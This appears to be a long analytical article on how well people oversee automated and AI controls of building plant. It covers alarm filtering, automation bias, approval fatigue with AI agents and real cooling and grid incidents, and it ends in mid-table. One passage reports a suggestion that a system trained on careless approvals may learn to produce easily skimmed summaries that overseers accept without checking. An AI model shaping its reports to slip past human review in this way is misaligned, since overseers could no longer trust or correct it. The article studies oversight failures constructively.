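| | No filter | Suppresses 2% of real alarms | Suppresses 10% of real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms shown | 20,930 | 2,929 | 2,853 |
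| Reduction | none | 86% | 86% |
| Share of shown alarms that are real | 4.5% | 32% | 30% |
| Hazards missed, out of 1,000 | 50 | 69 | 145 |

The second filter misses more than twice as many hazards as the first, even though both could be advertised as giving "86% fewer alarms" and operators would notice little difference between them.

To find out how many real alarms a filter suppresses, the owner has to keep every alarm and have someone check the ones the filter would have hidden. If the filter suppresses none of 300 real alarms in a trial, the owner can be about 95% confident that it suppresses fewer than 1% of real alarms overall. A single building with 12.5 alarms a day, 4.5% of them real, would take almost a year and a half to produce 300 real alarms. The most important alarms are also the rarest, so a trial could easily end without one for a failed smoke fan.

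In a 2015 competition run by PhysioNet and Computing in Cardiology, teams wrote software to suppress false heart-rhythm alarms. The scoring penalised suppressing a real alarm five times as heavily as leaving a false one on. Tests of alarm filters in buildings should use a similar penalty, set higher for a smoke fan alarm than for an alarm about a warm meeting room. Language models still have little operating record in buildings.

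Ordinary repairs may achieve much of the same reduction with less risk. ABB says its engineers reviewed and redesigned the alarms at an Egyptian gas plant, cutting them from 400 to 8 every ten minutes, while shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. It gives no figures for a comparison plant. When engineers remove an alarm in such a review, they record the reason, so someone can later check whether they were right. A filter that decides afresh each time is harder to check, so letting it group and rank alarms is safer than letting it delete them.

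## How well do people notice and correct an automated system's mistakes?

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating process plants and aircraft takes away operators' routine work and leaves them the rare, difficult cases, while removing the daily practice that would prepare them. Her essay draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

She wrote that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Operators usually have to watch the automation and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over demands more skill than normal operation because something is already wrong with the plant and the usual actions may not work. Watching is hard because owners install a computer to make decisions faster or better than a person could,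 so a person can't check each one. In the trials with Trane, the software chose from up to 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes. An engineer could see whether a choice looked reasonable, but not whether it was the best one.

### Four ways to miss a mistake

A person may stop paying attention, trust the software too readily, lose track of what the plant is doing, or lose the skill to run it. These problems often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

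Even highly motivated people can't watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour, according to experiments from around 1950 cited by Bainbridge. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so alarms have to do it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone still has to notice if the alarms themselves stop working, as they did in Ohio in 2003.

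Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its silence, without adequate checking. It can lead an operator to do nothing or to do the wrong thing. An operator who sees no alarm may assume all is well while an archive slowly becomes too humid. Or the software may recommend stopping a second chiller because a faulty meter shows low flow, and the operator may agree even though another gauge on the same screen contradicts the meter. The bias lies in ignoring available evidence, not in trusting a system that is nearly always right. If bad commands are rare, most hunches that a command is bad will be wrong, for the same reason that most alarms for rare hazards are false.

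Operators who run a plant by hand keep a mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and plans than of raw readings. Bainbridge reports that they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An engineer woken at three in the morning starts without it, and building it could take as long as the whole 15-minute response assumed in the earlier examples.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a clogging cooling coil loses 5% of its remaining capacity each month. The control loop opens the water valve a little further each time, so the supply air stays at 14 °C and its temperature doesn't reveal the fault. If cooling is proportional to the valve opening and the valve starts at 60%, it reaches 100% after ln(0.6)/ln(0.95), or about 10 months, and the loop can then no longer hold the temperature. The Trane software's correction for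 a chiller sensor that read 2 °F too high was useful, but it could equally have kept anyone from noticing the faulty sensor. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor their own variables for unusual movements, such as the valve's gradual opening, and fail obviously instead of gradually.

Manual skill is hard to restore in an emergency. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. She argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for years may become an inexperienced one. In a building, an engineer who opens a chilled-water valve and sees no change after two minutes may open it further and make the air far too cold. It is then hard to tell whether the plant or the correction is at fault.

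Lisanne Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of those watching automated plants in 1983, who had once run them by hand. Building owners who adopt AI because they can't find enough technicians could face the same problem.

### What happens in experiments when the automation fails?

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early form of AI based on written rules. When the expert system failed, people who had lost awareness of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Those who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. The researchers concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

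A 2014 meta-analysis combined that experiment with 17 others, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. It found that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation).

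The experiments measured such different things that the team compared only rankings. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is

τ = (C − D) ÷ (number of pairs),

where C counts the pairs of conditions in which more automation went with a higher score and D counts the pairs in which it went with a lower one. If performance improves at each of three levels of automation, τ is 3/3, or 1. If one of the three pairs is reversed, τ falls to (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

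| Measure | Average τ | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 | 12 |

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the score for performance after the breakdown was −0.84, well below the average of −0.34. These scores are based on rankings, which show the direction of an effect but not its size, so the average doesn't show whether people took two seconds longer or two minutes longer. Most participants were students doing simplified tasks.

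The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the experiments that tested this change, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure is uncertain because apparently only two of the six experiments measured it. If the pattern is real, it matters for building AI that requires human approval. When the software proposes a setpoint, it has already selected the action, even though an engineer must approve it, whereas a report of a failing chiller leaves the engineer to choose a response.

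Experiments with professionals have given less consistent results. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews who used software to help them carry out written procedures in a full-scale simulator. The crews' awareness improved with more automation, but the researchers found no effect on performance during failures and no reduction in workload.

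Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant failed while the procedure software kept working, so the software might well have helped the crews deal with the failure. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked crews which plant variables were important, but a crew could know that a valve mattered without knowing whether it was open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real effect, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

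The first objection is convincing, even though it comes from the people whose theory was being challenged. An AI controller that works properly while a chiller breaks down poses a different problem from one that gives bad commands. The nuclear experiment offers some reassurance about the first problem but little evidence about the second. Tao (2021) also studied nuclear emergency procedures and found that a high level of automation brought good performance and lower mental workload, but reduced awareness. So even similar professional tasks have produced opposite results on awareness.

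Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which makes it hard to predict performance in them from laboratory data. By that reasoning, results from a nuclear control room are also a poor guide to how a lone engineer would perform in an office tower. Nobody seems to have tested how well building engineers can recover a simulated building plant from an AI controller's bad commands.

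### Taking over a car and taking over a building

Researchers have studied takeovers most thoroughly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies of cars that at least steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when holding a device or doing another visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

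A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reports the meta-analysis's finding that drivers with more time available generally take longer to respond but perform better. Response times measured under pressure may therefore show how fast people can take the controls, not how long they need to understand the problem. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis covered takeover time but not quality, and that it used averages, while collisions happen to the unusually slow drivers.

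Zhang and colleagues also found that situations with long average times had a wide spread of individual times, so planning around the average is risky. Suppose a building's engineers take 10 minutes on average to start correcting a fault, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for response times, one response in twenty will take more than about 19 minutes. If the plant allows only 15 minutes, some responses will start too late even though the average is within the limit.

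Drivers' response times don't transfer to buildings, because a driver is already at the controls, hears the warning at once and can see the road, while a building engineer may be on another floor, talking to a tenant or asleep, and may need to drive to the site before doing anything useful. What affects response time is more likely to transfer. A sound will probably prompt a faster response than an icon on an unwatched screen, and an engineer who has recovered the plant once will probably do it faster the second time.

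Other duties affect people's awareness in both cars and buildings. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers lost awareness when they did other things while the car drove itself. But Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies recorded many more glances away from the road under partial automation, while others didn't. It is clearer that building engineers' attention is divided, because other work takes up most of their day.

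### Does an operator fail only one time in ten?

Process engineers often have to put a number on a person's response. In layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), they take the expected frequency of a fault and multiply it by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed:

harm per year = faults per year × p₁ × p₂ × …

An operator's response to an alarm is commonly assumed to fail one time in ten, the same planning figure that appears in HSE's guidance on control systems. This figure applies only if the operator has enough time, clear information and suitable training, and if the alarm doesn't depend on the equipment that caused the fault.

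Suppose a bad command stops the cooling of a server room once every five years, and a backup cooler with its own thermostat fails to start one time in ten. The estimated risk of overheating then depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about the operator.

| Assumption | Probability that the operator's response fails | Server room overheats |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for the operator | 1 | once in 50 years |
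| One-in-ten credit at all times | 0.1 | once in 500 years |
| One-in-ten credit for the 50 staffed hours a week, no credit otherwise | 0.73 | once in about 68 years |

The operator in the last row is just as competent as the one in the row above but is present for only 30% of the week. The row assumes that faults are equally likely at any hour and that nobody can respond in time when the building is empty.

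The one-in-ten figure is reasonable for a rough comparison of designs if the conditions hold. Akintoye and Harrow found that the conditions didn't hold for three faults in a petrochemical plant, because the operator had too little time. The operator of the illustrative data hall would also have too little time, with under seven minutes before the hall reaches its limit. Operators also can't be counted as a safeguard if a stuck temperature sensor misleads both the AI controller and the alarm.

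Two alarms to the same person don't reduce the failure rate to one in a hundred, as multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 would suggest. Suppose half of the failures happen because the engineer is unreachable, which is 5% of the time, and the other half are independent mistakes. The chance of a mistake when the engineer is reachable is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3%. Both alarms then fail with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 0.053,

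or about one time in 19. Phoning a second engineer would help much more than sending the first one another text.

The credit also covers only responses to an alarm. The analysis doesn't measure how often operators notice bad commands on a screen or reject them when software asks for approval, so it gives no basis for assuming they would do either nine times out of ten.

An owner can test the figure with unannounced drills. If an operator's true failure rate were one in ten, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So 29 drills without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in ten. At one drill a month, that would take almost two and a half years. The drills would have to include nights and weekends, because results from weekday mornings may not hold at other times.

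### Approval fatigue and AI agents

AI agents built on language models can now carry out long, multi-step tasks, and developers often have them ask a person for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising these agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. People who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. Unlike with alarm fatigue, each request looks like a decision, and saying yes is the quickest way to get on with the work.

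This position paper bases its case on other people's research. It cites four sources on approval fatigue. One is a post by the AI company Anthropic about a feature for skipping permission requests, which the company has an interest in promoting. Another is a working paper on traps for AI agents, and a third is an anonymous website on coding patterns. The fourth is a 2013 study of boredom and distraction among people supervising several unmanned vehicles, published long before today's agents. The effect is plausible, but these sources provide little direct evidence of how often people approve bad actions.

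The evidence for lost skill is better, though it mostly concerns people who use AI rather than supervise it. The closest parallel is an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at several medical centres, which examined endoscopists' skills after exposure to AI during colonoscopies. The study followed professionals doing their normal work, but other changes at the same time could have affected the results. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from checking a cooling plant. For the loss of awareness, they cite Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment.

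Research on software developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) is closer to the job of supervision. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it found that experienced developers treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An engineer who reads an AI controller's summary and checks that there are no alarms takes similar shortcuts. These shortcuts save time but fail when the summary is wrong or nobody has set an alarm for the problem. The research describes how people cope with too much to review, but doesn't show that supervising made them worse at reviewing.

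A building controller could easily make more decisions than a person can properly review. If it acts every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day. Approving them all would take 96 minutes at 20 seconds each, or 9.6 hours at two minutes each, and even two minutes is quick for checking a chiller plant. If one command in a thousand is bad, the approver will see one about every three and a half days. Under these conditions, a signed approval is weak evidence that a person examined the command. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving approval for actions that need human judgement and grouping related steps into one review. For chillers, approving a daily operating plan would be more sensible than approving 288 setpoints.

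Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat careless approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the system may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that people accept without thinking. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it. It might arise in a language model trained on engineers' approvals, but not in a conventional controller rewarded for low energy use.

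The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a person evaluates a search result before using it, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise. Adapting may also be harder in buildings because people need to know about a mistake to learn from it, and an engineer who approves a poor setpoint at noon may never connect it with a complaint at four o'clock.

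### When automation helps, and how people stay in practice

In the 2014 meta-analysis, the benefit of automation during normal running was stronger and more consistent than the harm after a breakdown. Automation also works far more often than it fails, so these problems don't mean that people would do better without it. The reduction in workload was less certain. Six of the 12 experiments found it, four found no effect and two found that more automation meant more work. Bainbridge describes one study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer. The same could happen with advisory software in a plant room.

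Automation can also help during an emergency. In flight studies that Bainbridge cites, pilots planned further ahead during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. They reported less planning when the problem came from outside conditions and the autopilot was handling it. A building engineer facing a failed chiller may likewise do better to leave the ordinary temperature loops in automatic, because switching the whole building to manual adds dozens of small tasks when the engineer needs to concentrate on the chiller.

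Practice is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or training them on a simulator where that isn't practical. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

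Some operators find their own ways to practise manual control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She took this as a sign of how much their skill mattered to them. Before disciplining anyone for unexplained overrides in the night log, a building owner might ask whether the operators were practising.

Experience with failures probably matters as much as practice during normal operation. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let participants see the automation fail during training, so the results may overstate the problem for people who have had such training. In the driving studies, even one earlier takeover was associated with a faster response.

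Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. A building owner could reduce this risk by keeping planted commands from reaching the equipment and telling the operator about each one immediately afterwards. Managers should use the results for training and staffing. If they use them to rate individuals, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, operators will learn to spot the tests.

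Another approach is to have people write down their own decision before seeing the software's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in an experiment that measures of this kind can reduce overreliance on AI, though users may like them less. This step would be excessive for routine setpoints but worthwhile before shutting down a hospital's last working chiller.

Displays that make the automation's activity visible help in some cases. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with such displays. The displays improved performance with automation that controlled individual components, but the third experiment didn't reproduce the benefit with automation that took over whole procedures, which is closer to what vendors now promise for buildings. It is fairly simple to show an engineer why a valve is at 80%,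 but the engineer may not have time to read an explanation of why software has changed how the whole plant will run for the next six hours.

Bainbridge noted the irony that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training. If a building needs a real takeover once every two years and three engineers share the duty, each engineer handles about one every six years. Quarterly drills would give each of them 24 practice takeovers over those six years, if all three take part in every drill.

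## What happened when operators had to intervene in real emergencies?

Reviews of real emergencies show how long each step of the response took and what condition the equipment was in when someone acted. The best-documented building case here is the loss of cooling at a Microsoft data centre in Sydney in 2023. Two cooling failures in 2026, at an Amazon data centre in Virginia and a hospital in Portsmouth, are less well documented. None of the three is known to have involved an AI controller. The crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and the Iberian blackout of 2025 come from other industries and also involved conventional automation. People had far less time to respond in those two emergencies than in the building cases.

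### Sydney: the water was too hot for a restart

On the evening of 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment about 18 miles from Microsoft's data centres in Sydney. The grid voltage dipped, and chillers in several buildings shut down. The early times in the table come from Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023), which summarises Microsoft's preliminary review. The last three times come from Microsoft's final review, as reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*.

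| Time (UTC) | Minutes after the dip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:41 | 0 | The voltage dips and chillers shut down |
| 08:43 | 2 | Five chillers serving two data halls fail to restart |
| 10:30 | 109 | Monitoring software detects storage and database failures |
| 11:15 | 154 | Repeated attempts to restart the five chillers have failed |
| 11:34 | 173 | Shutdown of the equipment in the two halls begins |
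| 12:12 | 211 | The chillers are running again |
| 13:30 | 289 | The halls are back at operating temperature |
| 15:10 | 389 | All the equipment has power again |

The two halls had seven chillers, five running and two on standby, and needed at least four. All five running chillers stopped and only one standby unit worked, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. That left about a quarter of the minimum cooling. The stopped chillers should have restarted automatically, but a chiller needs water flowing through it, and the pumps never received the run signal the chillers were supposed to send.

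Two spare chillers gave little protection because the same dip affected the whole plant. In Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* (2023), the security consultant Joe Weiss considers the loss of five signals at once so improbable that he raises the possibility of an attack, though he offers no evidence of sabotage. One dip had just hit all five chillers, so a weakness in how they handled it could easily stop them all. If the failures were independent and each chiller had a 5% chance of failing to restart, all five would fail together about three times in ten million, and his suspicion would be fair.

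Across the site, 13 rooftop chillers needed a manual restart. Technicians went from building to building, restarting them one at a time. By the time they reached the last five, the water in the cooling loop was so hot that running it through the chillers would have damaged them, so a self-protection mechanism blocked the restart. Microsoft gave this explanation in both of its reviews.

Those five chillers served the two halls that lost service. The technicians had apparently restarted the other eight, which makes Sydney a rough natural experiment. The same team used the same procedure after the same voltage dip, and it worked on the chillers they reached early. The buildings also had different heat loads, but the eight restarts are evidence against the suggestion in iTnews that more staff would only have reached the same result sooner.

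Once the interlock had tripped, the hot water kept the chillers off while the servers continued to heat it. Trying the restart again couldn't solve this, but switching off servers greatly reduced the heat entering the loop. The water then cooled below the threshold, and the chillers were running 38 minutes after the shutdown began. A cooling engineer may not have the authority to switch off servers.

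It is less clear who decided on the shutdown. Brent Ozar Unlimited's timeline lists a decision at 11:34, but Microsoft said in its preliminary review, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*, that thermal warnings from the equipment "directed" the shutdown "by design". The final review partly reconciles the two accounts. Some equipment shut itself down as the halls warmed, and the on-site team began switching off the rest remotely at 11:34.

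### Was Sydney short of staff?

In its preliminary review, Microsoft said the night team was too small to restart the chillers quickly on such a large site, and that its emergency procedure was slow when so much equipment failed at once. It temporarily raised the team from three to seven. In the final review, it said the original team could have prevented the outage by restarting the chillers with the highest heat load first. It also said the count of three included only the people who could reset chillers, and that other operations staff were on site.

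An example with invented figures shows how the order could matter. Suppose a team needs eight minutes to restart each chiller. Eight of the chillers serve a lightly loaded building, where the water takes two hours to become too hot for a restart. The other five serve a heavily loaded building, where it takes 45 minutes. If the team starts with the eight, it reaches the five after 64 minutes, when they are already locked out. If it starts with the five, it finishes them after 40 minutes and the eight after 104, so all 13 restart in time.

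More technicians would also help. If seven worked 7/3 times as fast as three, each chiller would take about 3.4 minutes, and even in the wrong order the team would finish all 13 after about 44.6 minutes, just inside the 45-minute limit. Changing the order costs less than doubling the night shift and leaves a wider margin, provided somebody has worked out the deadlines beforehand.

Microsoft's revised explanation is therefore plausible, but it also suits the company, which had just admitted to having too few people on duty. Testing it would require the water temperature in each loop and the time of each restart. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, which assesses data-centre operations, would not say, without a proper staffing calculation, whether three or seven technicians were enough. He had seen the same failure elsewhere, when spare equipment did not start after a power event and the water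 quickly became too warm for any chiller to restart.

Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data-centre operations in the Asia-Pacific region, described technicians racing onto the roofs to restart the chillers. He thought the software should have done this automatically, and Microsoft changed its chiller management system accordingly. Technicians will no longer have to rush to the roofs in most future voltage dips, but they will have had less practice when the automatic restart next fails, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. John Booth, an energy consultant quoted by Data Center Dynamics, thought the dip should have triggered the backup generators before the cooling failed, and that Microsoft should have tested the whole sequence.

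### When should staff have given up on the chillers?

Services began to fail about 109 minutes after the dip. This was far longer than the few minutes available in the example data hall described earlier, partly because one chiller was still working. If four chillers exactly match the heat load, one removes a quarter of the heat, so the loop warms at three-quarters of the rate it would with no chillers and takes a third longer to reach any given temperature limit.

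During that time, staff could have switched off some of the servers while the water was still cool enough for a restart. They would have accepted a certain outage to avoid a possible larger one. Suppose a controlled shutdown costs six hours of service, and waiting too long costs 46 hours, the upper figure for the actual outage in Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*. If p is the probability that the restarts will fail, waiting has an expected cost of 46p hours. An early shutdown is the better choice when

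46p > 6,

which means when p exceeds about 13%. By this measure, staff should give up on the chillers while they still expect to save them.

The six hours are an assumption, and hours are a crude measure because a bank and a photo archive don't lose the same amount in an hour of downtime. Still, the calculation may help explain why people tend to wait. A manager who shuts down early causes an outage that everyone can see, and afterwards nobody can prove that the chillers would have failed to restart. An operator who knows the temperature of the halls but not of the water also can't tell how long it will remain possible to restart the chillers. Microsoft's follow-up work included better reporting of the chilled-water temperature, so that staff could decide earlier whether to shut down equipment or move work to other sites.

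### Why the outage outlasted the heat

The halls were back at operating temperature less than five hours after the dip, and most services had recovered by 22:40 on the first day. The rest took days, until 3 September, because the heat had already damaged some of Microsoft's storage hardware.

Microsoft's diagnostic software couldn't examine the damaged storage machines because they were offline. Technicians had to remove components and put them back one by one to find which ones kept a machine from starting. They replaced several parts, then temporarily reinstalled some of the faulty originals to recover the data. Meanwhile, another automated system approved outdated requests and marked healthy machines as unhealthy, which slowed the work further.

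A cluster holding more than 250,000 databases then failed. Some were unavailable, some had intermittent connections and others worked normally, so Microsoft struggled to tell which customers were affected. It had no well-tested tool for moving databases out of a cluster in that condition, so engineers used scripts and had to handle each move manually. As Brent Ozar Unlimited points out, customers without a copy in another data centre had to start their own disaster recovery, but Microsoft couldn't say which customers needed to.

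The emergency began much later for customers than for the technicians on the roof. The energy software firm Global-Roam first noticed failures at about 20:40 local time, two hours after the voltage dip, and a staff member began investigating 15 minutes later. By 21:52 the firm had concluded that it had few options and would have to wait for Microsoft, according to Global-Roam's *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023). At 22:35 it received notice that AEMO, which operates Australia's main electricity market and helps to run the grid, had declared a major incident because the dip had also disrupted its own applications in the same region.

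### Virginia and Portsmouth in 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a similar failure in northern Virginia in May 2026. At 5:25 pm Pacific time on 7 May, it announced it was investigating problems with virtual servers in one of the region's zones, which are groups of data centres designed to fail separately. At 5:53 pm it reported rising temperatures in a single data centre, where some hardware had lost power "during the thermal event", according to the updates copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS later confirmed that a cooling failure had caused the overheating, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. AWS's description of the power loss doesn't make clear whether staff or automatic protection switched off the hardware.

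AWS had two possible interventions, which worked at very different speeds. One was to move work away from the hot building, and within a few hours AWS had directed traffic for most services to other zones. In updates collected by the outage tracker IsDown (2026), AWS advised customers to use those zones too and warned that new servers would take longer than usual to set up. Moving work protected services that could run elsewhere, but it didn't help virtual servers and storage volumes on hardware that had already lost power. Trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase stopped, according to The Stack's *AWS outage halts Coinbase trades*.

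Restoring the cooling took longer. AWS's work to bring extra cooling capacity into service went more slowly than it had expected, according to an update repeated in Palo Alto Networks' *AWS us-east-1 outage impacting Cloud NGFW Services* (2026). Couchbase's *Performance Degradation in AWS US-EAST-1 (AZ use1-az4)* (2026) records that AWS had marked the incident as resolved by 05:17 UTC on 9 May, about 29 hours after its first notice, although a small number of servers and storage volumes were still impaired. None of these updates shows when the cooling failed or how long staff took to notice, so this case can't be tested against the response-time formula as Sydney can.

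On 24 June 2026, during a heatwave, several chillers failed at Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026), which runs the hospital, declared a critical incident. Temperatures rose in the operating theatres, the catheter laboratories used for heart procedures, the scanning rooms and the digital systems. Engineers were already on site. The trust said patients were safe, but it postponed some planned care.

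The chillers were running again by the next day, but the critical incident at the hospital continued. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust said the infrastructure was taking much longer than normal to cool down because of the extreme heat. The trust ended the incident on 27 June, once engineers had repaired the equipment and restored full cooling capacity.

Hot weather slows recovery in two ways, since it adds heat to the building and reduces the amount that an air-cooled chiller can remove. The temperature falls only as fast as the spare capacity allows:

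recovery time = C × ΔT ÷ (cooling capacity − heat load),

where C is the building's heat capacity and ΔT is the number of degrees it has to fall. Suppose a plant normally has a capacity of 1.2 MW for a load of 1 MW, which leaves 0.2 MW to spare. If a heatwave cuts the capacity by 10% and raises the load by 5%, the plant has 1.08 MW for a load of 1.05 MW. The spare capacity falls to 0.03 MW, and the same recovery takes almost seven times as long. These figures are invented, but they show how a repaired chiller can appear to make hardly any difference.

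Southampton's hospital, about 20 miles from Portsmouth, intervened before its chillers failed. It switched off some radiology equipment and temporarily closed several theatres because the chillers were running at full capacity and at risk of "catastrophic failure", its board heard in July, according to V2 Radio's *Southampton hospital reports increased deaths and rise in strokes in June heatwave*. Sydney had made no such early shutdown. Closing theatres delays operations, and nobody can know whether the chillers would have failed otherwise. The two hospitals also have different plants, so Portsmouth might not have been able to avoid its failure in the same way. But intervening early let Southampton choose which rooms to close, while the areas that warmed up in Portsmouth depended on which chillers failed.

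### The 737 MAX: the cut-out worked but the trim wheel would not move

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was far too high. In response, conventional flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down by changing the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that sets the aircraft's balance, or trim.

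The pilots had an override designed for unwanted movement of the stabiliser. Two cut-out switches disconnect the electric motor that drives it, and the pilots then move it by turning a cockpit wheel connected to it by cables. About two minutes into the flight, they used the switches and the motor stopped. The override worked in the narrow sense that the software could no longer push the nose down.

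But the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had left it. Its position was a released consequence, and the pilots had to reverse it by hand. They tried the wheel and couldn't move it, because of the force of the air on the tail. That force grows with the square of the speed:

F ∝ ½ρv²,

where ρ is the density of the air and v is the speed. At 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, the force is (340/250)², or 1.85 times, what it would be at 250 knots with the tail at the same angle. The aircraft went faster than 340 knots. The pilots were also pulling back on the control column to hold the nose up, which moved the elevators at the rear of the stabiliser and added to the load on the mechanism they were trying to turn. Easing off the column would have reduced that load but let the nose drop when the aircraft was already close to the ground.

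About two and a half minutes after the cut-out, the flight recorder registered brief electric trim commands from the pilots, which means the motor had power again. Restoring power was the only quick way to move the stabiliser, but it also reconnected MCAS. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived.

Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. Ethiopia's accident investigators concentrated on MCAS and the false sensor reading. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the software had caused the dive but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the pilots' actions. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and less power would have kept the speed down and the wheel easier to turn. These views can both be true, because the override depended on the pilots keeping the speed moderate while dealing with several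 warnings at once, and the emergency itself made that harder.

The manual controls in Sydney and over Ethiopia worked early on, but stopped working once the water was too hot and the aircraft too fast. Nobody had reversed those changes in time. Testing the overrides in normal conditions, with cool water and a slow aircraft, would have missed the problem.

### Iberia: twenty-four seconds

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the official investigation page of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. A panel of 49 experts investigated it, led by people from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary.

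The blackout was the first of its kind in Europe because the voltage rose too high. On an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth between equipment and the electric and magnetic fields around it without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power, and a surplus of it raises the voltage. A transmission line both produces and absorbs it. The surplus from a line is roughly

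Q = BV² − 3XI²,

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are properties of the line. Suppose a line produces 60 units of reactive power and absorbs 60. If the current halves, the line still produces about 60, but it absorbs only a quarter as much as before, or 15, and the surplus of 45 pushes the voltage up. Lightly loaded lines are therefore a problem on a grid that is already close to its upper limit.

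Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, people switched these reactors by hand. Significant variations in voltage had begun at 10:30 that morning, so the operators had two hours in which their actions mattered. When power began to oscillate across the grid, Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure that damped the oscillations. The procedure also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected reactors to raise the voltage when it was low during the oscillations. By 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

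The final sequence then ran as follows.

| Time | Seconds after the first loss | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
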